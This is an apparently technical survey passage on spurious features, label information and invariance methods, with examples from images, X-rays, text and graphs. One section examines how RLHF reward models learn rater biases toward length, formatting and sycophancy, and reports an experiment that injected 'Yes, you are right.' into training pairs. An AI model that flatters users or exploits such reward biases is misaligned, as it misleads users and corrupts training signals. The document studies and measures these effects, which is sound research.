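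Testing the claim requires separating the *recorded label*, which is the entry in the data set, from the *intended property* it stands for. The Y in I(Y;S|C) is the recorded label, because that is what training uses. If an annotator types "camel" whenever a distant animal stands on sand, the background adds information about the recorded label, even when cows and camels are equally common on sand and the background provides no information about the species.

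The direct way to measure I(Y;S|C) is to change the background behind the same animal and see whether people change their answers. Counting disagreements among annotators is no substitute. If C and S together make up the picture, then

H(Y|C) = I(Y;S|C) + H(Y|C,S).

Disagreement between annotators about a single picture reflects the last term, the uncertainty about the label that remains when everything in the picture is known. It doesn't show how much information the background adds. Suppose the same brown smudge appears on grass in half the pictures and on sand in the other half. If every annotator calls it a cow on grass and a camel on sand, they never disagree, yet the background adds one bit of information about the label. If each annotator instead flips a coin to choose between the two labels, two annotators disagree half the time and the background adds nothing.

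### Photographs

Most studies that separate objects from backgrounds test models rather than annotators. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and combined them with other backgrounds. Models classified pictures better than chance from the background alone. When backgrounds were chosen to mislead them, models misclassified up to 87.5% of pictures whose foregrounds they could classify correctly. More accurate models tended to depend less on backgrounds.

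This shows that backgrounds carry information about the label and that models use it, so I(Y;S) is positive. It does not test the claim about annotators, because the researchers kept the object's label when they swapped the background, which assumes that the label depends only on the object.

*Object Recognition with and without Objects* (Zhu, Xie and Yuille, 2017) compared how well networks and people recognize objects. Networks trained on backgrounds did much better than people when both saw only the background, but people did better than networks when both saw only the object. This indirectly supports Ahuja and colleagues, since it suggests that people rely more on the object than networks do.

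Their exception for blurred objects also has support. In *Putting Visual Object Recognition in Context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2020) varied the surroundings of objects in natural photographs and asked people to name the objects. The surroundings helped, especially when the object was small, so the background does affect how an annotator would label such pictures. They measured accuracy rather than bits, and their pictures were not a random sample of any training set, so I(Y;S|C) for a whole data set can only be inferred. It is probably low when hard pictures are rare. Suppose one picture in 50 shows an object that nobody can identify from the object alone, and annotators label those pictures entirely by their backgrounds and the rest entirely by the object. The background then adds at most 0.02 bits per picture on average with two possible labels, and at most 0.2 bits with 1,000, as in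 ImageNet.

Repeated judgments of the same picture could help to find the hard pictures. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, collected about 50 judgments for each of 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. By the equation above, these judgments give an estimate of how uncertain the label remains given the whole picture. To learn what the background contributes, researchers would have to collect judgments again with the backgrounds altered.

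Ahuja and colleagues classified two data sets by assumption, and there are different reasons to doubt each classification. Camera traps often take bursts of frames, at night or with the animal half out of view. A biologist who knows which species live at a site, or who has seen the next frame, can label a picture in which the animal is barely visible. The background identifies the site, so it can then provide information about the label that the visible part of the animal does not.

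In the COCO pictures, the color of the artificial background usually follows the object's class, so the label affects the color directly. The invariant features are then fully informative only if the cut-out object determines its class. Whether the original annotators needed the background is not the question here, because they never saw the colored ones. If an annotator recognized a spoon because it lay beside a bowl, the spoon may be hard to identify once it is cut out, and the color would then help. Even with perfect labels, a background can help a model that sees the object less clearly than the annotator did, as in the earlier example of the blurred photograph.

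### Medical images

The labels in large X-ray collections often come from radiologists' reports. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes one such collection, for which software extracted disease names from the reports. Each label is meant to record whether the patient has a disease, or whether the X-ray shows it, but it records whether the software found the disease in the text.

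A radiologist often knows why another doctor ordered the X-ray and what earlier scans showed. Loy and Irwig (2004) reviewed studies in which clinicians read tests with and without such information, and found that it generally made the readings more accurate. The recorded label can therefore depend on facts outside the image. Those facts can also affect the image itself, for example when very ill patients are X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. In the causal graphs, the patient's history is a common cause U of the label Y and the spurious feature S, so the path Y ← U → S stays open even when the appearance of the lungs is known.

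Chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, are a clearer case. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) found drains in about 80% of the positive examples of collapsed lung that they examined. A model trained on these labels was much worse at detecting the condition in patients without a drain, who still need a diagnosis. Because the drain is an effect of the diagnosis, it shows that a doctor has already found a collapse even when the collapse is too small to see clearly. The drain therefore adds information about both the recorded label and the disease.

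Label rates also differ between hospitals. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports that 34.2% of the X-rays from one hospital system had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% from another. A network could identify almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from. In a data set with equal numbers from both, the source alone would provide 0.16 bits of information about the label. It is unknown how much of this information would remain for someone who had read the lungs correctly. The conclusion that spurious features add information about X-ray labels is therefore an inference from how clinicians make the labels, but it is a stronger inference than the one that they add none for photographs.

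### Text

Language researchers have used two criteria for calling a feature spurious, and *Informativeness and Invariance* (Jacob Eisenstein, 2022) shows that they differ. Under the *informativeness* criterion, which Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021, a single feature, such as one word, is spurious if it correlates with the label at all, because a text's meaning depends on how its words combine. Under the *invariance* criterion, a feature is spurious if changing it would leave the label unchanged.

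A feature can correlate with the label without affecting it, or affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose a data set contains the phrases "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" equally often, each labeled by whether it expresses approval. Half the phrases with "not" are positive, and so are half of those without it, so "not" by itself carries no information about the label. Yet adding "not" to "good" or "bad" reverses the label. Eisenstein concludes that almost every feature correlates with the label to some degree, so only knowledge of the subject can identify which correlations could harm a model.

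Neither criterion is equivalent to I(Y;S|C) > 0. The word "not" gives no information about the label on its own, but gives a full bit once the adjective is known. A word that merely accompanies approval can help predict the label on its own but add nothing once the meaning is known. A list of words that correlate with the label therefore does not show whether a data set is fully informative.

How people produce the data matters at least as much. SNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs, each with one of three labels for how the sentences relate. Crowd workers received a sentence and a label and wrote a second sentence to fit, so the label caused the text, as in anticausal prediction. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that a simple classifier could predict about 67% of the labels from the second sentence alone.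 Writers asked for a contradiction, for example, tended to use words such as "nobody".

If the meaning of the two sentences always determined the label, these habits would give no further information about it. When a pair is ambiguous, a word that reveals which label the writer had in mind does add information, but only about the recorded label. It doesn't help a reader judge whether one sentence follows from the other.

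*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports a more direct test of annotators, in which people rated tweets in African American English. Raters who had been told about the dialect were less likely to call the same tweet offensive. Since the words were identical, the label depended on how raters reacted to the dialect as well as on what the tweet said. Nobody has converted this effect into an estimate of I(Y;S|C).

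### Preferences between answers

The claim of Ahuja and colleagues faces its hardest test when people judge quality instead of naming an object. Developers of language models show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. A *reward model* learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score r, usually by assuming that

P(first answer preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is again the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, a procedure called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. The intended property is which answer is better, and the recorded label is which one the rater chose.

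Suppose length is unrelated to quality, but raters choose the better answer 90% of the time when it is longer and only 60% when it is shorter. Knowing which answer is better leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the rater's choice. Also knowing which is longer reduces this to 0.72 bits. Length therefore adds 0.09 bits of information about the recorded label, but none about quality. Accuracy would not reveal this, because the best guess is the better answer whether or not length is known, and that guess is right 75% of the time.

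A reward model that fits these choices exactly gives the better answer an advantage of 1.30 points and the longer answer an advantage of 0.90. If the score rises in proportion to length, a worse answer scores higher when its extra length is twice what was usual in training, because 2 × 0.90 is more than 1.30. A language model trained to maximize the score can easily produce such answers. More comparisons would not help, because the reward model has already learned the recorded labels correctly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes this argument about *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. It finds that if raters favor answers that affirm a user's position, even the best reward model that unlimited data could produce will favor agreement.

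Methods based on invariance also have trouble when every group of raters prefers longer answers to the same degree. The relation between length and the recorded label is then the same in every environment, so length counts as an *invariant* feature, and comparing groups gives no reason to reject it. The objection to length comes instead from a view about what makes an answer good.

### Do raters reward agreement and length?

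In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human preferences. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowd workers who imagined they had asked the questions themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The researchers had a language model grade how much each answer agreed with the user, from 0 to 6, and judge whether the user's claim was valid. On test items, the model matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

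The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, in percentage points.

| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested claims about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
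| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In most comparisons with valid claims, a good answer should agree, so the positive numbers there may reflect quality. The last row is better evidence, because agreement should not make an answer better when the user is wrong. In that row, Chatbot Arena's voters chose the more agreeable answer much more often than the less agreeable one, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. The relation between agreement and the recorded label therefore changes sign between sources, as expected of a spurious feature. The sources also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, so the raters may not explain the whole difference.

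In all three collections, ties in agreeableness were the most common result. Knowing only which answer is more agreeable, or that they tie, provides 0.013 bits of information about the rater's choice in HH-RLHF, 0.011 in Chatbot Arena and 0.0005 in Community Alignment. These values of I(Y;S) follow from the overall percentages. The study does not measure I(Y;S|C), which could be larger or smaller. Measuring it would require holding the quality of the answers fixed. For example, the preferred answers to invalid claims might also have been clearer.

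*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) proposes a measurement with the same limit. It scores both answers in a pair along a sycophancy direction in a model's internal activations, subtracts the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's, and averages the differences across pairs. High scores for both answers would mean only that the data contain sycophancy, but a positive average means that training on the pairs selects for it. The difference can still be positive because the better answer happens to agree with the user.

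Evidence is mixed on whether people's preference labels depend on the length of an answer. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and length, sentiment and politeness each had little influence alone. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on data in which the preferred examples were shorter on average, at 623 tokens (words or parts of words) against 707. The model's scores still had a correlation of 0.53 with length on a separate benchmark.

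Li and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary training produces a preference for length that is absent from the data. They may be right, but averages cannot establish it. Raters might reject long answers for containing more mistakes and still favor the longer of two equally correct answers. Longer answers on the benchmark may also be better.

Comparing an answer with an altered version of itself avoids much of this difficulty. If the alteration changes only the style, any consistent preference must come from the style. If raters chose the altered version 60% of the time, knowing which version was altered would give 0.03 bits of information about their choice in each pair. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people and four reward models on altered answers. The reward models' preferences differed from people's by more than 50% for vagueness and jargon, but only by about 15%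 for structured formatting. Their preference for agreeable answers resembled people's, though it was not exactly as strong.

This design comes closest to measuring what style adds to content, at least for alterations such as formatting. Vagueness is harder to treat as style, because a vague answer usually contains less information. The results also suggest that some of the reward models' biases come from the raters, so the recorded labels depend on them, while others arise or grow in training. Correcting ordinary training could remove the biases it adds without contradicting the labels.

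Language models now often replace human raters, and they differ from one another much as groups of people do. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted reward models to the preferences of several language models instructed to follow the Claude constitution, which discourages sycophancy. The weight on sycophancy was negative for GPT-OSS, but near zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma. Clear instructions about the intended property did not guarantee that the labels would follow it.

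### Reward models that try to ignore style

Several research groups have tried to keep length and flattery out of the reward with the methods from earlier sections. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use an information bottleneck in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short list of numbers that should predict the rater's choice while retaining little else about the text. They reason that raters may care about detail but that length itself is irrelevant to preference.

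With Llama2-7B as the underlying model, InfoRM predicted 73.7% of held-out choices about helpfulness, compared with 73.6% for an ordinary reward model. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, InfoRM was 46.9% accurate and the ordinary model was 40.6% accurate. Language models trained with InfoRM also wrote much shorter answers. These results are roughly what one would expect if the discarded information was redundant in the original data and unreliable elsewhere. They do not prove that the information was redundant, because a model can lose a feature that adds information and still be just as accurate, as in the example with the 90% and 60% rates.

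If raters reward length, however, length is a simple way to predict their choices, and a bottleneck will tend to keep it unless the penalty is strong. Li and colleagues similarly object that general compression cannot guarantee the removal of a particular bias. Their method, DIR, penalizes the information that the reward model's internal representation carries about a feature the researchers name in advance.

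To test DIR on sycophancy, the researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one answer in some training pairs. In one version, 40% of pairs received the phrase, and it went to the preferred answer 70% of the time. At test time, the researchers added it to the rejected answers. An ordinary reward model chose correctly in 82.6% of these comparisons, InfoRM in 87.2% and DIR in 88.6%. InfoRM's general compression thus provided most of the benefit, despite the lack of a guarantee. Because the researchers placed the phrase according to the label, the experiment shows how the methods handle a known partially informative feature, but not that human raters create one.

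Their experiment with bold type indicates that a reward model can learn a bias from very little information. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the two answers were identical except that one was in bold, and the researchers marked the bold one as preferred. Content cannot explain the choice in those pairs, so the formatting adds a full bit of information about each label. The average over the whole data set is 0.007 bits per pair if bold type adds nothing elsewhere. The ordinary reward model still came to prefer bold answers 89% of the time, which DIR reduced to 51%. The low figures for agreement in human data are therefore little reassurance about what a reward model will learn from that data.

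DIR can also remove too much, because it penalizes all information about length, including the part that accompanies quality. Suppose the longer answer is better 70% of the time. If a reward model always chooses the better answer, its choices carry 0.12 bits of information about which answer is longer, and forcing that to zero would make it choose worse answers. Only the information about length that remains once quality is known should be zero. In the experiment on length, DIR lowered the correlation between reward and length only from 0.53 to 0.47, and it is hard to say what the correlation should be without a separate measure of quality.

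The question of which label is meant arises more directly for causal reward models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the representation of each answer into a "causal" part, which determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part, which is supposed to hold features such as length. A second predictor uses the non-causal part to predict raters' choices, and training alters the representation to make these predictions fail.

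The causal part has to predict the same choices. If raters reward length, then length helps predict their choices and must not remain in the other part, so both requirements push it into the causal part. Yang and colleagues report less sensitivity to length and sycophancy and better results than earlier methods. That could happen if these features were mostly redundant in the training data, or if the bottleneck on the causal part was strong enough to drop them. But assuming that length does not affect the true reward is no reason to expect a method trained on recorded choices to leave it out.

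*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) avoids this conflict in its theory by assuming that the true reward depends only on causal attributes and that the training target is the difference in true reward between two answers, so raters' own tastes never enter the labels. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its model of how the data arise, the non-spurious factors can be identified even without a measured proxy for the spurious ones. Both papers assume that the features they keep are fully informative about the intended property, which leaves open whether real raters fit their models.

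In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) also define spurious features by the true reward. A feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the question and the other listed features are known. This is close to the condition for fully informative features, but applied to quality instead of the rater's choice. They add that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features cause the true reward. Length may count as relevant only because it stands in for several things that do matter, such as detail.

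Lamparth and colleagues also show that removing one bias can strengthen another. When they penalized length while training a small Llama model, its answers became shorter as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. None of 30 published methods for reducing such biases came with enough evidence to show that it had removed the bias instead of shifting it or overcorrecting. They recommend training a language model on the corrected reward and then checking its answers for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy together.

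*BiasReducer* (2026) separates several such features at once. It finds the direction that corresponds to length by using answers rewritten to be longer or shorter. *From Constitutions to Control* more simply builds the reward from a list of readable criteria, including sycophancy. Anyone can then see that the weight on sycophancy is positive and make it negative. If the raters did favor flattery, this change makes the reward predict their recorded choices less accurately, and the developers have to decide that this is acceptable.

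## Can training data show which case holds?

Suppose a hospital's data contain two features of a scan, A and B, and a yes-or-no diagnosis. A always agrees with the diagnosis, and B disagrees with it 10% of the time. At least two explanations fit these data. In the first, A is a tumor that determines the diagnosis, and B is swelling that usually accompanies a tumor. In the second, B is the tumor, doctors get the diagnosis wrong in 10% of cases, and A is a mark they draw on the scan after diagnosing a tumor.

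If half the diagnoses are positive and errors are equally common in both directions, the two accounts imply the same joint distribution, so more scans from this hospital would not help anyone choose between them. In the first account, the tumor is fully informative, and a model can ignore the swelling without losing predictive information. The tumor is only partially informative in the second, where ignoring the mark loses 0.47 bits per scan.

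Data from a second hospital might help. If B disagrees with the diagnosis 20% of the time there, its relation to the label is unstable, which rules out the second account as long as modularity holds. But A could still be a mark that doctors draw in both hospitals, with the real tumor missing from the recorded features. Data from several environments can show that a feature is unstable, but not that a feature that has been stable so far will remain stable. The fourth view concerns what outside information could show this.

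### Measuring what a recorded feature adds

The question is easiest to answer when the data set records both C and S and there is good reason to believe that C is invariant. One can then estimate I(Y;S|C) directly. If the features take few values, this only requires counting how often each combination of Y, S and C occurs and putting the frequencies into the formula.

The estimate has to be made separately for each environment, because pooling the data can hide a dependence. Suppose 25% of labels don't match the shape, and the background differs from the label 10% of the time in one country and 90% of the time in another. In each country, the background adds 0.41 bits of information about the label beyond what the shape provides. If the two countries' data are pooled in equal amounts, the background matches the label half the time and adds no information.

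Estimates from counts also tend to be too high, since chance produces some association in any sample. If S really adds nothing, the average estimate from n examples is roughly

(|Y| − 1)(|S| − 1)|C| / (2n ln 2) bits,

where |Y|, |S| and |C| are the numbers of values each variable can take. With two values each and 1,000 examples, this is 0.001 bits. With two labels, 100 backgrounds and 50 kinds of animal, it is still 0.036 bits after 100,000 examples. One remedy is to shuffle S at random among examples with the same C and repeat the calculation many times. The shuffled data show how large an estimate chance alone produces.

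Counting does not work for continuous features. The usual alternative is to train one predictor on C and another on C and S, then compare their log loss on held-out data. The difference also includes whatever each model failed to learn. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2020), Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved that if a test rarely gives false positives under any continuous distribution in which Y and S are independent given C, it also rarely detects a real dependence. Useful tests therefore need an assumption, such as that P(Y|C) changes smoothly with C.

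A small estimate does not prove that dropping S is harmless, either. A feature that adds 0.01 bits of information about a yes-or-no label could still raise accuracy by up to 6 percentage points, according to the inequality that links accuracy to information.

### Why a learned C makes the answer unreliable

Photograph datasets have no column that records the animal's shape. A check that uses a trained network's representation as C instead can find that the background adds predictive information when it doesn't, or fail to find it when it does.

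A representation that captures the shape imperfectly makes the background look informative, as in the earlier example of a blurred photograph. If the representation already contains the background, however, the background looks uninformative. For example, after ordinary training on Colored MNIST, the representation already contains the color. Adding the color again provides no new information, so the data would appear to be fully informative when they are not.

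Chen and colleagues study the second problem using a representation that contains the invariant features C and some spurious features F that looked invariant during training. They look for a part Z of this representation such that the remaining features add no information about the label once Z is known, but Z adds some once the remaining features are known. They prove that, under their causal assumptions, Z is either C alone or C and F together. Conditional mutual information therefore cannot be used to determine whether Z includes F.

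### Features that look invariant only in training

Chen and colleagues (AAAI 2024) call the features in F *fake invariant features*. They look stable in combination with C, but their own relation to the label changes between environments. This problem typically arises when there are fewer environments than spurious features. It can always arise in the fully informative case, because the whole input then has a stable relation to the label.

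Chen and colleagues start from InvRat, a method that looks for a representation that predicts the label so well that also knowing the environment does not improve the prediction. A variant called IIB also limits how much information the representation keeps about the input. Chen and colleagues argue that this limit does not reliably remove the fake invariant features, F. They prove that some mixture of F and the invariant features, C, scores at least as well as C and F together. This result is weaker than it sounds because it does not compare the mixture with C alone, which is the comparison that matters.

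Their own method adds a small network that selects part of the representation. It minimizes

H(Y|Z) − λH(Y|rest),

so the selected part Z should predict the label well and the rest should predict it badly. On its own, this objective favors the wrong answer. In the two-dimensional example, where the label equals the shape and the background copies the shape with 10% errors, selecting only the shape gives 0 − 0.47λ. Selecting both features leaves nothing in the rest and gives 0 − λ, which is lower. Chen and colleagues therefore add a reward for mutual information between the selected part and the rest. That reward is 0.53 bits if the network selects only the shape and zero if it selects both, so the shape wins if the reward has a larger weight than λ.

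To test the method, they built a data set of digits with both kinds of spurious feature. Each digit's color depends on the digit itself, as in the ten-color data set. Each digit also comes with a CIFAR-10 photograph that depends on the label, after 25% of the labels were randomly changed. The table gives accuracy in percent on test data in which the photographs, the colors or both are randomized.

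| Method | No shift | Random photographs | Random colors | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 | 11.9 | 13.8 | 10.1 |
| IRM | 94.5 | 59.6 | 53.4 | 50.1 |
| IRM with bottleneck | 96.1 | 67.0 | 70.4 | 59.7 |
| InvRat | 89.3 | 63.4 | 65.8 | 60.9 |
| InvRat with selection | 91.7 | 64.5 | 69.2 | 64.4 |
| IIB | 96.8 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 66.2 |
| IIB with selection | 95.2 | 70.2 | 70.5 | 68.4 |

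Selection helped most when the colors were random, as the theory predicts. However, ERM's results are hard to explain. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when only the photographs were random, which suggests that it ignored the colors, but it also fell almost to chance when only the colors were random. In a second data set with different pictures, four of the seven accuracies without a shift match those from the first data set to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. On five collections of real images, selection raised the average accuracy of IIB from 63.4% to 64.4%, compared with 61.6% for ERM. The paper's results tables give no margins of error.

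### Learning without environment labels

All these methods need to know which environment each example came from. Without that information, even a simple distinction can become impossible.

Suppose two features are separate, imperfect copies of the label. In one scenario, the first feature is wrong 15% of the time everywhere, while the second is wrong 10% of the time in one country and 20% in another. In the other scenario, the features swap roles. If the two countries supply equal amounts of data and the features' errors are independent within each country, the pooled data are the same in both scenarios, with each feature wrong 15% of the time, independently of the other. We could tell which feature is stable if we knew which country each example came from, but without that information no method can do better than guess which one it is.

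Several methods try to reconstruct environments by grouping the data without environment labels. Lin and colleagues showed in *ZIN* (2022) that this is impossible in general without further assumptions or information. Their method uses an auxiliary variable, such as when or where each example was collected. It learns to divide the data by this variable in a way that reveals which features are unstable, then trains an invariant predictor on the parts.

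The auxiliary variable must meet two conditions. It must add no information about the label once the invariant features are known, because otherwise dividing the data by it would make C look unstable. Also, for each spurious feature, some division of the data by this variable must change how that feature relates to the label. Choosing such a variable requires knowing how the data arose. The year a photograph was taken might work if cameras moved to new fields over time, but not if annotators' standards also changed over those years.

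A follow-up paper, *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023), drops the auxiliary variable. Its method learns to divide the data by attributes of the input that are independent of the label, and the paper proves that this works under certain conditions on the data. The conditions are needed because independence from the label is not enough. In the earlier example of poor light, the feature that signaled annotators' mistakes was independent of the label. But if the data is divided by that feature, the shape matches the label 96% of the time in one part and 25% in the other, so an invariance method would reject the shape.

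Reconstructed environments help less in the fully informative case. Like real environments, they can reveal that a model uses the background alone, but not that it uses the background alongside the shape if the shape is also fully informative within each environment.

### Methods for graphs that face both cases

Models that classify graphs usually have to work without environment labels, so researchers in this area have designed methods for both fully and partially informative features. A molecule, for example, is a graph whose atoms are nodes and whose bonds are edges. The aim is to split each graph G into an invariant part Ĝc, which determines its class, and a remainder Ĝs. (The hats mark parts that a model has estimated.)

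CIGA, which Yongqiang Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022 in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, compares graphs with the same label. Its first version maximizes I(Ĝc;Y), but only over parts of limited size that maximize

I(Ĝc;Ĝ′c|Y),

where Ĝ′c comes from another graph with the same label. The hope is that the two graphs come from different environments, so what they share beyond the label is the invariant part. This version requires someone to specify the size of that part. The second version drops this requirement. It maximizes I(Ĝc;Y) + I(Ĝs;Y) and requires the remainder to carry no more information about the label than Ĝc does.

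Halder and colleagues object to both changes. If the invariant features are fully informative, the true remainder has no unique information about the label, but maximizing I(Ĝs;Y) rewards unique as well as redundant information. If the invariant features are only partially informative, the new requirement can exclude the correct split. In the example where the background copied the label, the background carried more information about the label than the shape did, so the correct split violates the requirement.

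A successor, GALA (*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, 2023), adds an *assistant model* trained in the ordinary way. GALA assumes that the assistant will rely on spurious features. It compares graphs that the assistant classifies correctly with graphs of the same class that it misclassifies, and keeps what they have in common. For photographs, an assistant that relies on the background classifies cows on grass correctly and misclassifies cows on sand, so GALA would keep the cow, which appears in both groups.

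The comparison picks out the wrong feature if the assistant follows the shape. With noisy labels, the assistant is then wrong about pictures that an annotator mislabeled. Among pictures labeled "cow", the ones it gets right show cows and the ones it gets wrong show camels. If the background copied the label, what the two groups share is the grass. GALA therefore needs assumptions about which correlation is stronger. One is, roughly, that the same correlation is stronger in every training environment. This excludes the example with the two countries, where the unstable feature was stronger in one and weaker in the other. Knowing whether the stronger correlation is the spurious one still requires a person's judgment or something like the assistant's bias.

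In the fully informative case, the spurious correlation can never be the stronger one. Since S adds nothing to C,

I(Y;S) ≤ I(Y;C,S) = I(Y;C).

An assistant model that learned the ideal predictor would follow the invariant part, and with noise-free labels it would make no mistakes for GALA to compare. GALA then depends on ordinary training failing to find that predictor, for instance because the spurious part is easier to learn. The same inequality partially tests which case holds. If a spurious feature carries more information about the label than the invariant features do in any environment, the invariant features are only partially informative. If it carries less, either case is possible.

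### Maximizing redundant information

Halder and colleagues' method, RIG, keeps GALA's comparison but instead maximizes I(Y;Ĝc) plus the redundant information that Ĝc and Ĝs share about the label. It does not reward information unique to the remainder, Ĝs.

Redundant information is hard to compute, so the method estimates a lower bound. It searches for a function of Ĝc and a function of Ĝs that always return the same value and predict the label as well as possible. Training alternates between improving these functions and improving the split.

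The exact bound can be far too low. In the two-dimensional example, the shape and the background have 0.53 bits of redundant information about the label. But all four combinations of shape and background occur, so a function of the shape can always agree with a function of the background only if both are constant. Constants carry no information, so the bound is zero. Halder and colleagues replace exact agreement with a penalty for disagreement. The resulting estimate can be more useful, but it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

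The table compares the methods on graphs with two pieces. One piece is a house, cycle or crane shape, and the task is to name it. The first percentage is how strongly this piece correlates with the label, and the second is the strength of the spurious correlation. The table also includes a graph version of Colored MNIST and one of six tests on drug molecules, which split the data by molecular structure. The drug score is the area under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 50%.

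| Data | ERM | CIGA, second version | GALA | RIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces, 80% and 60% | 77.4 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| Two pieces, 80% and 70% | 74.6 | 70.7 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| Two pieces, 80% and 90% | 50.8 | 49.2 | 76.5 | 77.8 |
| Two pieces, 70% and 90% | 42.1 | 38.6 | 64.4 | 65.6 |
| Colored MNIST | 20.8 | 22.6 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Drug molecules | 62.1 | 65.8 | 65.5 | 67.2 |

Halder and colleagues do not say which benchmarks are fully informative, but some can be classified using the inequality above. The spurious correlation is stronger than the invariant one in the third, fourth and fifth rows, so those datasets must be partially informative. CIGA did no better than ERM in two of these three rows and only slightly better in the other. The first two rows could belong to either case. GALA also worked on those two, even though the invariant correlation is stronger there, which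 may be because the spurious piece was easier for its assistant to learn.

The evidence for redundant information itself is weak. RIG's advantage over GALA on the two-piece graphs is at most 1.3 points, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 4.8 points over five runs. Halder and colleagues tuned an additional setting for RIG and reported the best result. When they left out the step that estimates redundant information, accuracy on the third data set fell only from 77.8% to 77.0%.

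They also measured how much information the two learned parts provide about the label in that data set. The predictions from the remainder had no unique information and only 0.004 bits of synergy with those from the invariant part. The data are partially informative, but these numbers would suggest fully informative features if used to test the condition. Because the numbers describe predictions from learned parts on test data, they show how testing with a learned C can mislead.

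### Asking for the label of an altered example

Deng and Jia use a more direct kind of outside information. In their counterexamples to the information bottleneck, spurious features separated the classes perfectly, so no amount of training data could have shown that they were spurious. Someone who knows the task can tell by looking at an example in which only those features have changed.

Their method, *counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck* (CSIB), first trains a classifier with IB-ERM and finds the input directions it uses. It then makes two copies of one training example, setting the features in these directions to a large negative value in one copy and a large positive value in the other, and leaving everything else unchanged. A person labels both copies. If the labels differ, CSIB accepts the features. If the labels are the same, the features evidently do not affect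 the label, so CSIB removes those directions from the data and starts again with what is left.

For the cow-and-camel classifier, this means showing someone the same animal on grass and on sand. Both pictures get the same label, so the classifier must discard the background. CSIB works with data from a single environment because the person's answers provide the variation that would otherwise come from other environments.

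Deng and Jia prove that CSIB succeeds in linear classification when the spurious features are noisy versions of the invariant ones or follow the label. For the reverse case, where the invariant features are noisy versions of the spurious ones, the proof requires the spurious features to separate the training classes. It also replaces support overlap with the weaker assumption that every linear classifier on the invariant features that minimizes classification error in training also minimizes it in the new environments.

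Suppose that in training, a single measurement of shape is between 1 and 10 for cows and between −10 and −1 for camels. A cow with a value of 50 violates support overlap, but every threshold that works in training also classifies it correctly, so the weaker assumption holds. A cow with a value of 0.5 violates both assumptions, because a threshold of 0.8 makes no training errors but misclassifies this cow. The weaker assumption is more realistic, but the training data cannot confirm it because it concerns unseen environments.

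In the synthetic problem whose spurious features have lower entropy, the error with one training environment was 0.40 for ERM, 0.50 for IB-ERM and 0.00 for CSIB. After a random rotation of the features, CSIB's average error was 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.20, as would happen if four runs out of five were perfect and the fifth was no better than guessing. Deng and Jia attribute such failures to the use of variance in place of entropy. On their colored digits, CSIB reached 60.0% and was the only method to beat random guessing. Only CSIB was given answers about altered examples, so the comparison shows the value of that extra information more than the quality of the algorithm.

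The person's answer also has a limit: it shows that the features matter to the label, but it doesn't rule out spurious features among them. For example, a classifier with a weight of 1 on the shape and 0.9 on the background uses a single direction that mixes the two. The altered copies then differ in both shape and background, so the person labels them differently and CSIB accepts the mixture. This may have happened in the synthetic problem whose background always matches the animal, where CSIB accepted the first features it found but had an error of 0.22.

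Noise in the answers causes a different mistake. If 25% of labels are random errors, two copies with opposite shapes receive the same label 37.5% of the time, so CSIB would throw away the shape. Asking several people would make this less likely, but it would not help if people's labels really depend on the background, as with the brown smudge, because the answers would then correctly describe the recorded label. Photographs are also harder to alter than lists of numbers, and very large values may not correspond to a recognizable picture.

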